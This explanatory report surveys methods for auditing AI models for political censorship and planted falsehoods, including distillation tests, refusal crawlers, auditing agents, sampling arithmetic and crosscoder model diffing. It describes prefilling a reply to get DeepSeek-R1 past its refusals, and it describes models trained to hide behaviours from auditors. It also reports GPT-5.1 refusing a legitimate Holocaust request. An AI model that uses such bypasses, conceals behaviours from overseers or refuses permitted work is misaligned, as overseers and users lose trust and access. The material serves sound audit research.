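In July 2026 CTGT, an American company that customises models, reported that distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, had not transferred censorship. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, matching the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, for example, and four LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Each distilled model's gap was within one point of the gap for the GPT-OSS model it started from.

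| Teacher and student | Censored answers in the training data | Censorship in the student |
|---|---|---|
| R1 to DeepSeek's four Qwen-based models | Unknown, possibly a few | 0.26% to 0.30% of 10,030 questions |
| R1 to DeepSeek's two Llama-based models | Unknown, possibly a few | 0.15% and 0.25% of 10,030 questions |
| R1 to Qwen2.5-7B, by Naseh and colleagues | 30, on Taiwan | 95.5% of 200 Taiwan questions |
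| V4 Flash to GPT-OSS, by CTGT | None | Gap within one point of the original GPT-OSS |

Differences in training data explain most of this pattern. In the Taiwan experiment, Naseh and colleagues varied only the number of censored answers in the student's training data. CTGT's data came from finance exercises and contained nothing sensitive about China. Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that such data could hardly have taught the student to censor. He replied that the test was meant to find out whether a teacher's habits pass through unrelated material.

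The choice of student model explains less. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did, and suggested that its uncensored Llama base might be why. If so, DeepSeek's Qwen-based students should censor clearly more than its Llama-based ones, but the difference in the counts by Naseh's team is at most 15 questions in 10,000. Those counts covered refusals and stock answers, while Casademunt's team counted falsehoods, so the Qwen-based students could still contain more official framing.

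The student's base model matters more when the training data look harmless. In experiments Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS have different base models, so CTGT expected its result.

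Later work qualifies this rule. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer between different models was substantially weaker than within one model, but not absent. According to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), hidden traits can become easier to recover from a student as the amount of teacher-written data grows. CTGT used very little teacher-written data. One of the readers quoted its write-up as listing 176 training examples of one kind and 181 of another. A larger set of general conversations might transfer more of the teacher's habits, even if it included no questions about China.

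Semafor, which first reported the study, wrote that it undercut a leading American concern about Chinese open models. Semafor also noted that CTGT had tested only one pairing of teacher and student models and had not established why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything built on Chinese releases. However, it says the models it sells are not built from Chinese ones. It plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next.

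CTGT's result also doesn't apply to companies that further train a Chinese model, because their product starts from the censored weights. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. An auditor of a derivative therefore needs to know whether the Chinese model supplied the starting weights or only the training examples.

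### Releases with the censorship removed

Some companies retrain or edit Chinese models to remove their censorship. The American search company Perplexity made the best-known of these models, R1 1776, by training R1 further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to it and found no refusals or stock answers. They used Perplexity's API, so they tested the company's service rather than the weights it released.

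To check the new answers' accuracy, the team used two OpenAI models as judges. For 600 questions, they compared R1 1776's answer with one the team had induced the original R1 to give. One judge rated the original more accurate 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, but according to one of the judges, he was neither. These errors make a critic of the government seem more prominent, so a benchmark that tests only for refusals or party slogans would miss them.

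R1 1776 answered every question, but more often than not the judges found its answer less accurate than R1's. The comparison doesn't show how often either model was wrong, because each judge only picked the better of two answers. The researchers were also testing their own method of getting R1 to answer, so they had some stake in R1 winning.

For most other modified releases, the only measurements come from the seller. Interpretic AI graded its modified Qwen3.8-27B with its own judge, and Hirundo measured its own modified Qwen3-Coder. In July 2026 Multiverse Computing (2026), which edits and compresses models, announced uncensored versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6. It tested them on an internal benchmark that mixes Chinese political questions with other sensitive prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). It reported that response rates had become normal,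 but response rates don't measure whether the replies are true.

The same company had been more open about an earlier model. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) included the questions and code for its censorship tests, so outsiders can repeat them. The company also says it edited the weights without new training data. If so, any facts the edited model gives about Tiananmen were already in Qwen's weights, and the original model was suppressing them. R1 1776 provides no such evidence, because it may have learned its answers from Perplexity's 40,000 prompts.

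A model edited to stop refusing can still give the official account of a sensitive subject. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed by ablation. The model answered questions on subjects sensitive in China, but often played down human rights concerns and left out criticism of the government, especially in Chinese.

An auditor checking a modified release would have to grade its answers against outside facts, in both Chinese and English, and compare them with the original model's answers. The result would apply only to the version tested. For example, researchers later found censorship in a compressed copy of R1 1776.

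## Searching for suppressed topics without a list

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on a fixed set of political questions and found no censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports some censorship in a compressed copy of the model, found by getting the model itself to produce the topics to ask about.

A list of questions covers only the topics its author thought of, and some suppressed topics are hard to anticipate. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Few auditors would include a liquor company's accounts in a list of sensitive subjects. The benchmark, which wasn't designed to detect censorship, recorded only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts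 by Chinese models.

*ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of whether models give the same facts to different kinds of people, found something similar by accident. Of 37,500 queries, 95 returned errors even after repeated attempts, and about 70% of those errors were on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The errors on that topic all came from two models made by the French company Mistral. An overloaded server is unlikely to produce errors concentrated on one topic, but the errors alone aren't enough to tell whether a filter caused them.

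### How the crawler works

Rager and colleagues' crawler relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's reply, or of its reasoning, and letting the model continue. DeepSeek-R1 may refuse to discuss Tiananmen when asked directly, but if its reasoning already begins with "I know that", it can go on to describe the protests. The crawler uses the same trick to get lists of forbidden topics:

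1. It picks a starting term. The first is simply "a sensitive topic", and later ones come at random from the terms it has collected.
2. It asks the model about that term and begins the reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list. The crawler keeps the first ten entries, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
3. It removes duplicates. It translates Chinese entries into English, tidies the text and turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If an entry's embedding is too close to one already collected, the crawler drops the entry. Rager and colleagues chose the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
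4. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then gives those requests back to the model. If the model refuses at least three times, either to write a request or to answer it, the term counts as refused and becomes a possible starting term.

No single cut-off removed all the duplicates, so an LLM judge groups the remaining terms into topics at the end.

The fourth step is essential because a model forced to continue a list will write something whether or not it is true. An earlier version used a fixed question, "What do you think of [topic]?", and missed refusals that depend on how a user phrases a request. The newer version can also miss refusals, because the model under audit writes the test questions and may write mild ones. The threshold also tends to exclude topics that the model refuses only occasionally. If a model refuses a topic one time in four, the chance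 of at least three refusals in six independent tries is 17%.

### What the crawler found

Rager and colleagues measured how much the crawler misses by running it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers have published its safety training data. The data cover 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawler recovered 30 of them by the paper's detailed count, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly what it refuses recovered 28 and needed fewer prompts.

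Tulu is a weak test of the crawler's ability to find a narrow insertion, because most of its forbidden topics are broad, such as privacy violations and hate speech, and its developers had no reason to hide them. A developer who wanted to suppress one event would leave the crawler a much narrower topic to find.

The crawler was more useful on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests and China's political system. Asking the model directly about its rules had not revealed these refusals. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused many of the same illegal activities as the distilled model, but differed sharply from it on Chinese politics.

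This result seems to conflict with the finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's Llama-based distilled models censored at most 0.25% of the questions that R1 censored. Language may explain part of the difference. Naseh and colleagues asked their questions in English, whereas the crawler writes its requests in Chinese when a term contains Chinese characters, as most of the terms it collected from the DeepSeek model do. The crawler also searches for refusals and keeps only the terms that produce them, so it can return a long list even from a model that rarely refuses.

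The raw lists are untidy. The DeepSeek model's list includes the Russian invasion of Ukraine and COVID-19 vaccination, but also "any possible problems", which is too vague for an auditor to use. Other entries, such as content that could damage the country's image, resemble the wording of China's Interim Measures. A model could have picked up such phrases from the rules of any Chinese website, so their presence is not evidence that DeepSeek wrote them into its training instructions.

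The compressed copy of R1 1776 was a 70-billion-parameter version that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This rounding, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and is supposed to leave its answers almost unchanged. The 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit copy but had been running the 8-bit copy in its public service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

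The compressed copy refused even a plain request to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989. Perplexity's fixed list would probably have caught this too if the company had run it on the copy it was serving. The case therefore supports testing the deployed version more than it supports crawling.

### What the crawler misses

The crawler's main limitation is that it looks for refusals. If a model answers a question about Uyghurs fluently but falsely, the crawler records an answer and drops the topic. The crawler might therefore find few political topics in the Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested, which nearly always gave the official line instead of refusing.

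A crawler could check facts in its last step instead. Casademunt and colleagues used an LLM judge that scores accurate answers near 100, refusals at 50 and false answers near zero, so a confident falsehood counts as worse than a refusal. But such a judge needs accurate information about every topic the crawler brings up, including obscure ones.

An auditor could narrow down which answers to check by looking for skipped reasoning, which Naseh and colleagues also saw in R1. In Rager and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. It also did so in some short, harmless answers and in some longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's position, so an auditor could check the longer answers without reasoning first. This works only on models that display their reasoning, and it would stop working if a developer trained the model to write some reasoning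 every time.

Rager and colleagues add on their project page that the crawler finds only topics a model can name as forbidden, so it can miss a subject that the model always refuses but never lists. The results also depend on where the words are inserted. In a test on R1 1776, starting the list inside the model's reasoning brought up 16 of 17 topics, more than any other position, but missed historical events in China.

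Many companies don't allow prefilling. When Rager and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's API supported it, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. Models may also learn to recognise prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that tests based on it could become invalid if a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its reply and acts on this.

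### Searching for false answers

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding et al., 2025) introduces a search for factual errors that doesn't depend on refusals. The search starts with 40 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph, and the model under test answers them. When the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the search tests similar paragraphs next. It repeats this for 20 rounds, or 20,000 questions.

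This works well for ordinary ignorance, because a model that is wrong about one minor painter is often wrong about others. With an inserted falsehood about a famous event, the search may have no errors to follow, since the model could answer everything nearby correctly. If the search happened to start on a page about Xinjiang and the model answered falsely, the search would probably find the related pages quickly, but only because of a lucky start.

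*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) lets the model choose the subjects. The model writes an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then one on each suitable subject that article links to, and so on. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way, and a DeepSeek model and a Llama model produced about 120,000 each. Another model then splits a sample of the articles into claims and compares each claim with Wikipedia or other selected websites.

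In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. An inserted falsehood on a subject with little independent coverage would probably be among the unsettled claims. The method also doesn't measure omission or framing, as Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge in a September 2026 paper on the project's website. For example, an article on Xinjiang that left out the detention camps could get a perfect score.

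Letting the model choose the subjects also leaves gaps. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, although all three started from the same article. A model trained to avoid Tiananmen might never link to it, and its absence from 120,000 articles would look like chance.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search for whatever failure the auditor describes in words. Their program, SURF, starts with a large collection of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, it combines up to five features at a time to write about 360 prompts, and an LLM judge scores the replies from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. SURF keeps the worst failures and gives each feature the weight

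w(a) = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain feature a

It then draws features with larger weights more often. If questions about Chinese law keep producing bad answers, the next round contains more such questions.

In one search, Murray and colleagues looked for responses that wrongly contradicted the user. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In another search, they found that GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate request about the Holocaust. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in the training data, from which a model may learn, for example, to refuse anything that resembles a forbidden request. Because Tulu-3's training data are public, the researchers could trace some failures to particular parts of the data, but an auditor of a closed model can't do that. A refusal about a historical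 atrocity can therefore look like censorship even if no one intended it.

The same program could search for answers that favour a government by denying well-documented facts. That description would steer the search towards falsehoods the auditor has some idea of, but not towards a particular event. The judge would still have to recognise the falsehood.

### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent can base its next question on the last answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 56 versions of a Llama model that they had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. Some versions favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others were sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

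The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, another model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. On one version with the slant against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 with this tool. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

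The ten guesses make these figures generous. An auditor of a released model has no answer sheet and would have to investigate all ten.

Agents can also end up working from a list their designers wrote. In some of Sheshadri's runs, the agent received summaries of conversations between the target and another auditing program, Petri, which used 106 standard starting scenarios. The agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. Many of the scenarios concern sabotage, and the agent spent much of its effort following up ideas from them instead of exploring on its own.

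*Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this by starting mainly from real conversations between users and chatbots. Its program takes tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 replies to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing parts of the prompt to find the cause. This automates the kind of comparison CrowdStrike made by changing the client's name. Thirty replies are enough to reveal most falsehoods that appear only occasionally, but the investigator will flag only those it judges unexpected.

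With open weights, an auditor can also search a model's internal features without a topic list.

### How many questions are enough

If an auditor draws questions at random and finds nothing wrong, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how much could be wrong. Let p be the share of questions in the pool that would expose a false answer. The chance that n independent questions all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

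p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of questions in the pool would have produced a failure. In a pool of 100,000 topics, that still leaves room for 300 falsified ones.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of catching a falsehood at least once:

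n ≈ 3 / (q × r × s)

Here q is the share of topics that the developer has falsified, r is how often the model gives the false answer when asked about one of them, and s is the share of false answers that the judge catches.

| Falsified topics | How often the model gives the false answer | False answers the judge catches | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Always | All | 30,000 |
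| 1 in 10,000 | One time in four | All | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One time in four | 80% | 150,000 |

The questions have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of a question about Tiananmen test one topic thoroughly but provide almost no information about the other 9,999. Spreading the questions out is better even when the model gives the false answer only one time in four. In that case, asking about 120,000 random topics once each gives a 95% chance of catching a false answer, compared with 87% for asking about 30,000 topics four times each.

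The result also applies only to the pool of questions the auditor sampled from. If that pool comes from English Wikipedia, 120,000 clean answers put no upper bound on how often the model suppresses topics in Chinese.

Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect from these numbers. Song and colleagues spent about $29 to $77 per model to write and answer 20,000 multiple-choice questions, so 120,000 would cost less than $500 per model at the same prices. Free-text answers cost more to generate and grade. The main difficulty is working out which apparent failures are real.

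### False alarms

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of accurate answers, far better than the judges Frank tested. It would flag about 200 of 10,000 clean topics. In the search with 120,000 questions, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms, while the auditor could expect about three real catches.

A second judge with the same error rate would cut 200 false alarms to four, but only if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. Judges often misjudge the same vague or incomplete answers, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Yang and colleagues had a second model regrade all 21,708 responses in their study. They also required the judge to support each label with exact quotations from the response, which lets a person check a flag more quickly.

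A better judge would still flag a model's ordinary errors, because those answers are false. At the 1.2% rate that Saeed and Razniewski measured, the judge would mark about 120 of 10,000 claims as contradicted. Some of those verdicts would be mistakes. Of 99 claims that a person reviewed, the judge had marked 33 as "refuted", and the person marked only 24 that way.

The auditor can repeat a question to help separate insertions from the remaining errors. A model that gives four different names for Liu Xiaobo's wife is probably guessing. A falsehood is more likely to have been inserted if the model repeats it every time. The auditor can also compare the answer with those of other models, since an error they all make probably comes from training text they share. Neither check is conclusive, but they can reduce hundreds of flags to a number that a person can investigate.

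### Why a targeted search can't give a rate

Choosing the right topics to search saves far more work than improving the judge. Suppose that one topic in 10,000 is falsified, that it is among 200 politically sensitive ones, and that the model gives the false answer one time in four. Asking only about those 200 topics cuts the number of questions needed from 120,000 to 2,400. But if the falsified topic is not among the 200, no number of questions about them will find it. Song and colleagues' search gets better at choosing where to look as it runs. When they replaced its choices with random paragraphs, the overall error rate barely rose from round to round.

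The same selection makes the resulting percentages useless as estimates of how often a model fails. DeepSeek-V3 got 42% of the questions from Song's search wrong, but only 26% of an equal number from AutoBencher, another automated search. In SURF's search for wrongful contradictions by Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% of the final outputs were failures, but SURF had discarded prompts that Haiku handled well over many rounds, so Haiku's users would see such failures much less often.

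If a crawler tries 3,000 prompts and finds nothing, the auditor also can't use the 3/n bound to put the failure rate below 0.1%, because the crawler didn't draw its prompts at random from a defined pool. All 3,000 may have covered one small part of the subject.

An auditor can still measure a rate after a targeted search by drawing fresh questions. Murray and colleagues did something similar for individual prompts. They reworded each of the top 45 in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version. Most of the failures recurred at rates in the tens of percent. To measure a rate for a whole subject, such as Xinjiang, the auditor would define a pool of questions before seeing any answers and sample from it at random. A rate for the whole model, which a certificate might state, would need a separate random sample from a much wider pool.

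## Comparing the internal features of two models

Crawlers and investigating agents examine only a model's answers, so they miss any topic they don't ask about. With open weights, an auditor can instead use model diffing to look for features found in only one of two models, and use those features to choose which topics to investigate. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so that they don't have to reread the rest.

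Model diffing starts by translating both models' activations into features, because the raw activations can't be compared number by number. The 500th number in Qwen3-8B's activations, for example, doesn't correspond to the 500th number in those of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta.

### From activations to features

Halfway through Qwen3-8B, the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) form a list of 4,096 numbers. The model represents far more concepts than that, so it can't have a separate number for each one, such as Taiwan or refusing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation of how a model represents so many concepts, which is superposition. Under superposition, each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers, and the directions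 overlap. A single number therefore contributes to many unrelated concepts, and an auditor can learn little from it alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that an auditor trains to undo this mixing. Its encoder converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few features that remain:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

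Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (its "decoder vector") and b is a constant. Researchers call the whole set of features a dictionary. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises every feature in use, with λ setting the size of the penalty, so that the autoencoder represents each token with only a few features. If this works, many of the features, which nobody chooses in advance, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as references to Hong Kong's political status.

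### One dictionary for two models

Two separate autoencoders would produce two unrelated dictionaries, and the auditor would have to guess which features match. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder learns a single dictionary instead. Both models read the same text, and one encoder combines their activations into one set of feature strengths. Each model keeps its own decoder vector for every feature, dᵢᴬ or dᵢᴮ, so the same feature can point in different directions in the two models. The quantity to minimise becomes

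‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

After training, the auditor checks how much each model uses each feature by comparing the lengths of the two decoder vectors. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means only model B does, and 0.5 means they use it equally. The raw value can be misleading if the models' activation lists have different numbers of entries, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first divides each vector's norm by the square root of the number of entries in the corresponding list.

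An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose that a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it, but adds a penalty of 2 each time. The net gain is 3 if one model uses the feature and 6 if both do. Models contain more concepts than any dictionary has room for, so shared features take up most of the space. A feature exclusive to one model is included only if it activates often, which it tends to do by combining several unrelated concepts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two versions of a small Claude model, the exclusive features activated about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. This bias would make a narrow insertion hard to find, because it affects only one model and seldom activates.

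Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and report shared features as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared Google's small Gemma 2 model before and after its chat training. An ordinary crosscoder identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of these were also present in the earlier one. In some cases the penalty on features had shrunk a weak decoder vector to zero. In others the crosscoder had represented the same concept with different features in each model. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, largely fixed the problem.

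### Reserving space for the differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, removed the competition between shared and exclusive features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. Anthropic compares it to a French–English dictionary with separate sections for words that have no equivalent in the other language. The training minimises

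‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ(A, S)‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ(B, S)‖² + α L_aux

where x̂ᴬ(A, S) means that the crosscoder may rebuild model A's activations only from A's own features and the shared ones. The last term revives features that have stopped activating, and α is 0.03. A feature in A's part gets no credit for reducing the error in model B, so nothing pulls it towards being shared.

In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared, and BatchTopK kept about 200 active per token. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Both activations in a pair had to come from the same point in the text, but models split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another.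 The program therefore extends the span of tokens from each model until both spans cover the same text, then takes the activations at the last token of each span. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end graphics processors, and training took another day on one, which a university group could afford.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts. It usually also raised more false alarms. They accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can check those, but not a feature the crosscoder missed.

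Real models come with no list of true differences, so the researchers devised an "exclusivity score". They trained a separate linear map from model A's activations to model B's, used it to translate a feature, and steered each model with its own version of that feature. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. The new crosscoder's exclusive features got the top score of 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's. Each crosscoder accounted for 81.7% of the variation in the activations, so some of what the models compute was missing from both.

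A feature can receive the top score of 5 even when both models have the concept it represents. The score shows that a simple translation failed to reproduce the feature's effect, which can happen when two models handle the same concept in different ways. A random sample of features that scored 5 includes one in Llama for descriptions of hiking trails and one in Qwen for calendar calculations such as leap years, though both models can presumably discuss hiking and leap years. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise say that Llama may well have the concept of Communist Party alignment without having Qwen's particular direction for it.

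### What steering did

They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B's base on the output of a newer R1. Four of the features they found had these effects:

| Model | Feature | When suppressed | When amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "CCP alignment" | Discusses Tiananmen, which it normally refuses to do | Defends the Chinese government |
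| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | "CCP alignment" | Gives less censored answers | Produces propaganda |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "American exceptionalism" | No clear effect | Asserts American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Tries to supply song lyrics and book passages, mostly invented | Raises copyright objections to harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe |

Qwen normally declined to provide any information about June 4, 1989. With the feature suppressed, it described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature amplified, it said that the government's actions were "aimed at maintaining social stability and national unity". Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated this with 30 questions on sensitive subjects, and Claude rated how closely the answers followed the Chinese government's position. The ratings rose when the feature was amplified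 and fell when it was suppressed, while the same steering had almost no effect on Llama. This is evidence that the feature inside Qwen influences its answers, which comparing the models' answers alone can't provide.

The ratings covered alignment and coherence but not accuracy, so the evidence that suppressing the feature makes Qwen more truthful comes from individual examples. Qwen normally said that no country officially recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state, which is close to an inserted falsehood because several countries have formal diplomatic relations with it. With the feature suppressed, Qwen said only that recognition was not universal. In a less encouraging example, the DeepSeek model was asked about the effects of China's population controls. With the feature suppressed, it added the ageing population and the gender imbalance but still left out forced abortions and sterilisations.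 An auditor who treats the steered answer as what the model really knows could easily miss what the answer still omits.

Very strong steering also produces behaviour that no user would see. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified a narrower feature for Taiwan and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen answered that it was "the only legitimate government of China". Such answers help show what a feature represents, but they aren't evidence of how the model normally behaves.

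The Chinese feature in Qwen and the American feature in Llama have matching labels, but only the Qwen feature clearly affects the model's ordinary answers. Suppressing it changes those answers, so it must contribute to them. Suppressing the Llama feature has no clear effect, and Llama's ordinary answers about the United States were fairly balanced. The experiment therefore shows that someone could make Llama give boastful answers about America, but it gives little reason to think that Llama normally does so.

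The researchers also chose the name "CCP alignment" themselves. The automatic description of the Qwen feature is "terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent", and the persecution of activists and religious groups. That sounds more like recognition of a sensitive subject than support for the party. Frank distinguishes between recognising a topic and routing it to a particular kind of answer. If the feature only recognises the subject, suppressing it could still end the refusals, because the model would no longer detect that the subject was censored. Steering therefore shows that the feature plays a role in the censorship, but not whether that role is recognition or routing.

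According to the paper, the researchers expected to find ideological features because Rager and colleagues had already found censorship in a DeepSeek model, although Anthropic presents the alignment feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests miss. The copyright feature is better evidence of discovery, since the researchers didn't know beforehand that the two models differed in this way. It controls whether the model refuses, not what the model remembers, so suppressing it mostly produced made-up lyrics.

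### Thousands of candidates

Those features were a tiny part of the output. The part of the dictionary reserved for Qwen had 6,553 features, of which 5,929 were active. Claude wrote a description of each from the ten passages that activated it most, then tried to use the description to tell those passages apart from ten random ones. Of the descriptions, 5,129 passed this test. That was too many features to investigate by hand, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag the ones that might matter for safety. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. In the other comparison, 185 were flagged for the DeepSeek model and 276 for GPT-OSS.

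Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sex, hacking and other general safety subjects. Many were probably false alarms, because similar features appeared in both models' reserved parts. For example, Qwen and Llama each had an "exclusive" feature for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, though both refuse such requests in much the same way.

The flagging step also partly reintroduces the need for a list of topics, which the method is meant to avoid. Claude's instructions for flagging listed concerns including censorship, deception, prejudice and medical misinformation. A feature behind a false account of a company's finances might look harmless from its description and never be flagged for human review. The crosscoder is also less likely to learn a feature for a subject that the 100 million tokens seldom mention.

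Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Qwen–Llama crosscoder five times to see how stable the findings were. Three runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and one reserved 1%. They also trained an ordinary crosscoder once.

| Feature | New crosscoder (of 5 runs) | Ordinary crosscoder (1 run) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 | Found |
| American exceptionalism | 4 | Not found |
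| Chinese lending and "debt traps" | 3 | Not found |
| Hong Kong | 2 | Not found |
| Taiwan | 2 | Not found |
| Falun Gong | 1 | Not found |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 | Not found |
| South China Sea | 1 | Not found |

The broad feature is robust, although its description varied between runs. In one run it covered authoritarian governments in general, and in another the governments of China and North Korea. The ordinary crosscoder also found it, but ranked it only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who checked only the top thousand features would have missed it. The new method had five runs and the ordinary crosscoder had one, so the extra runs may account for some of the new method's longer list.

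Narrow features turn up much less reliably, and an audit for inserted falsehoods depends on them. If each run has a two-in-five chance of finding a feature, as for Taiwan, an auditor needs six runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At one in five, as for Falun Gong, the auditor needs 14. These figures are rough because they come from five runs with different settings. The settings themselves deserve testing. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), for example, trained 36 of the new crosscoders and 12 ordinary ones to study a single change in a model's behaviour.

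### The choice of comparison model

As with a comparison of answers, the results depend on the reference model. The alignment feature stood out in Qwen because Llama had nothing equivalent. Had the auditor compared Qwen with another censored Chinese model, the crosscoder would probably have put the feature among the shared ones, which the auditor would not examine. The auditor also needs both models' weights, which rules out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's closed models as references.

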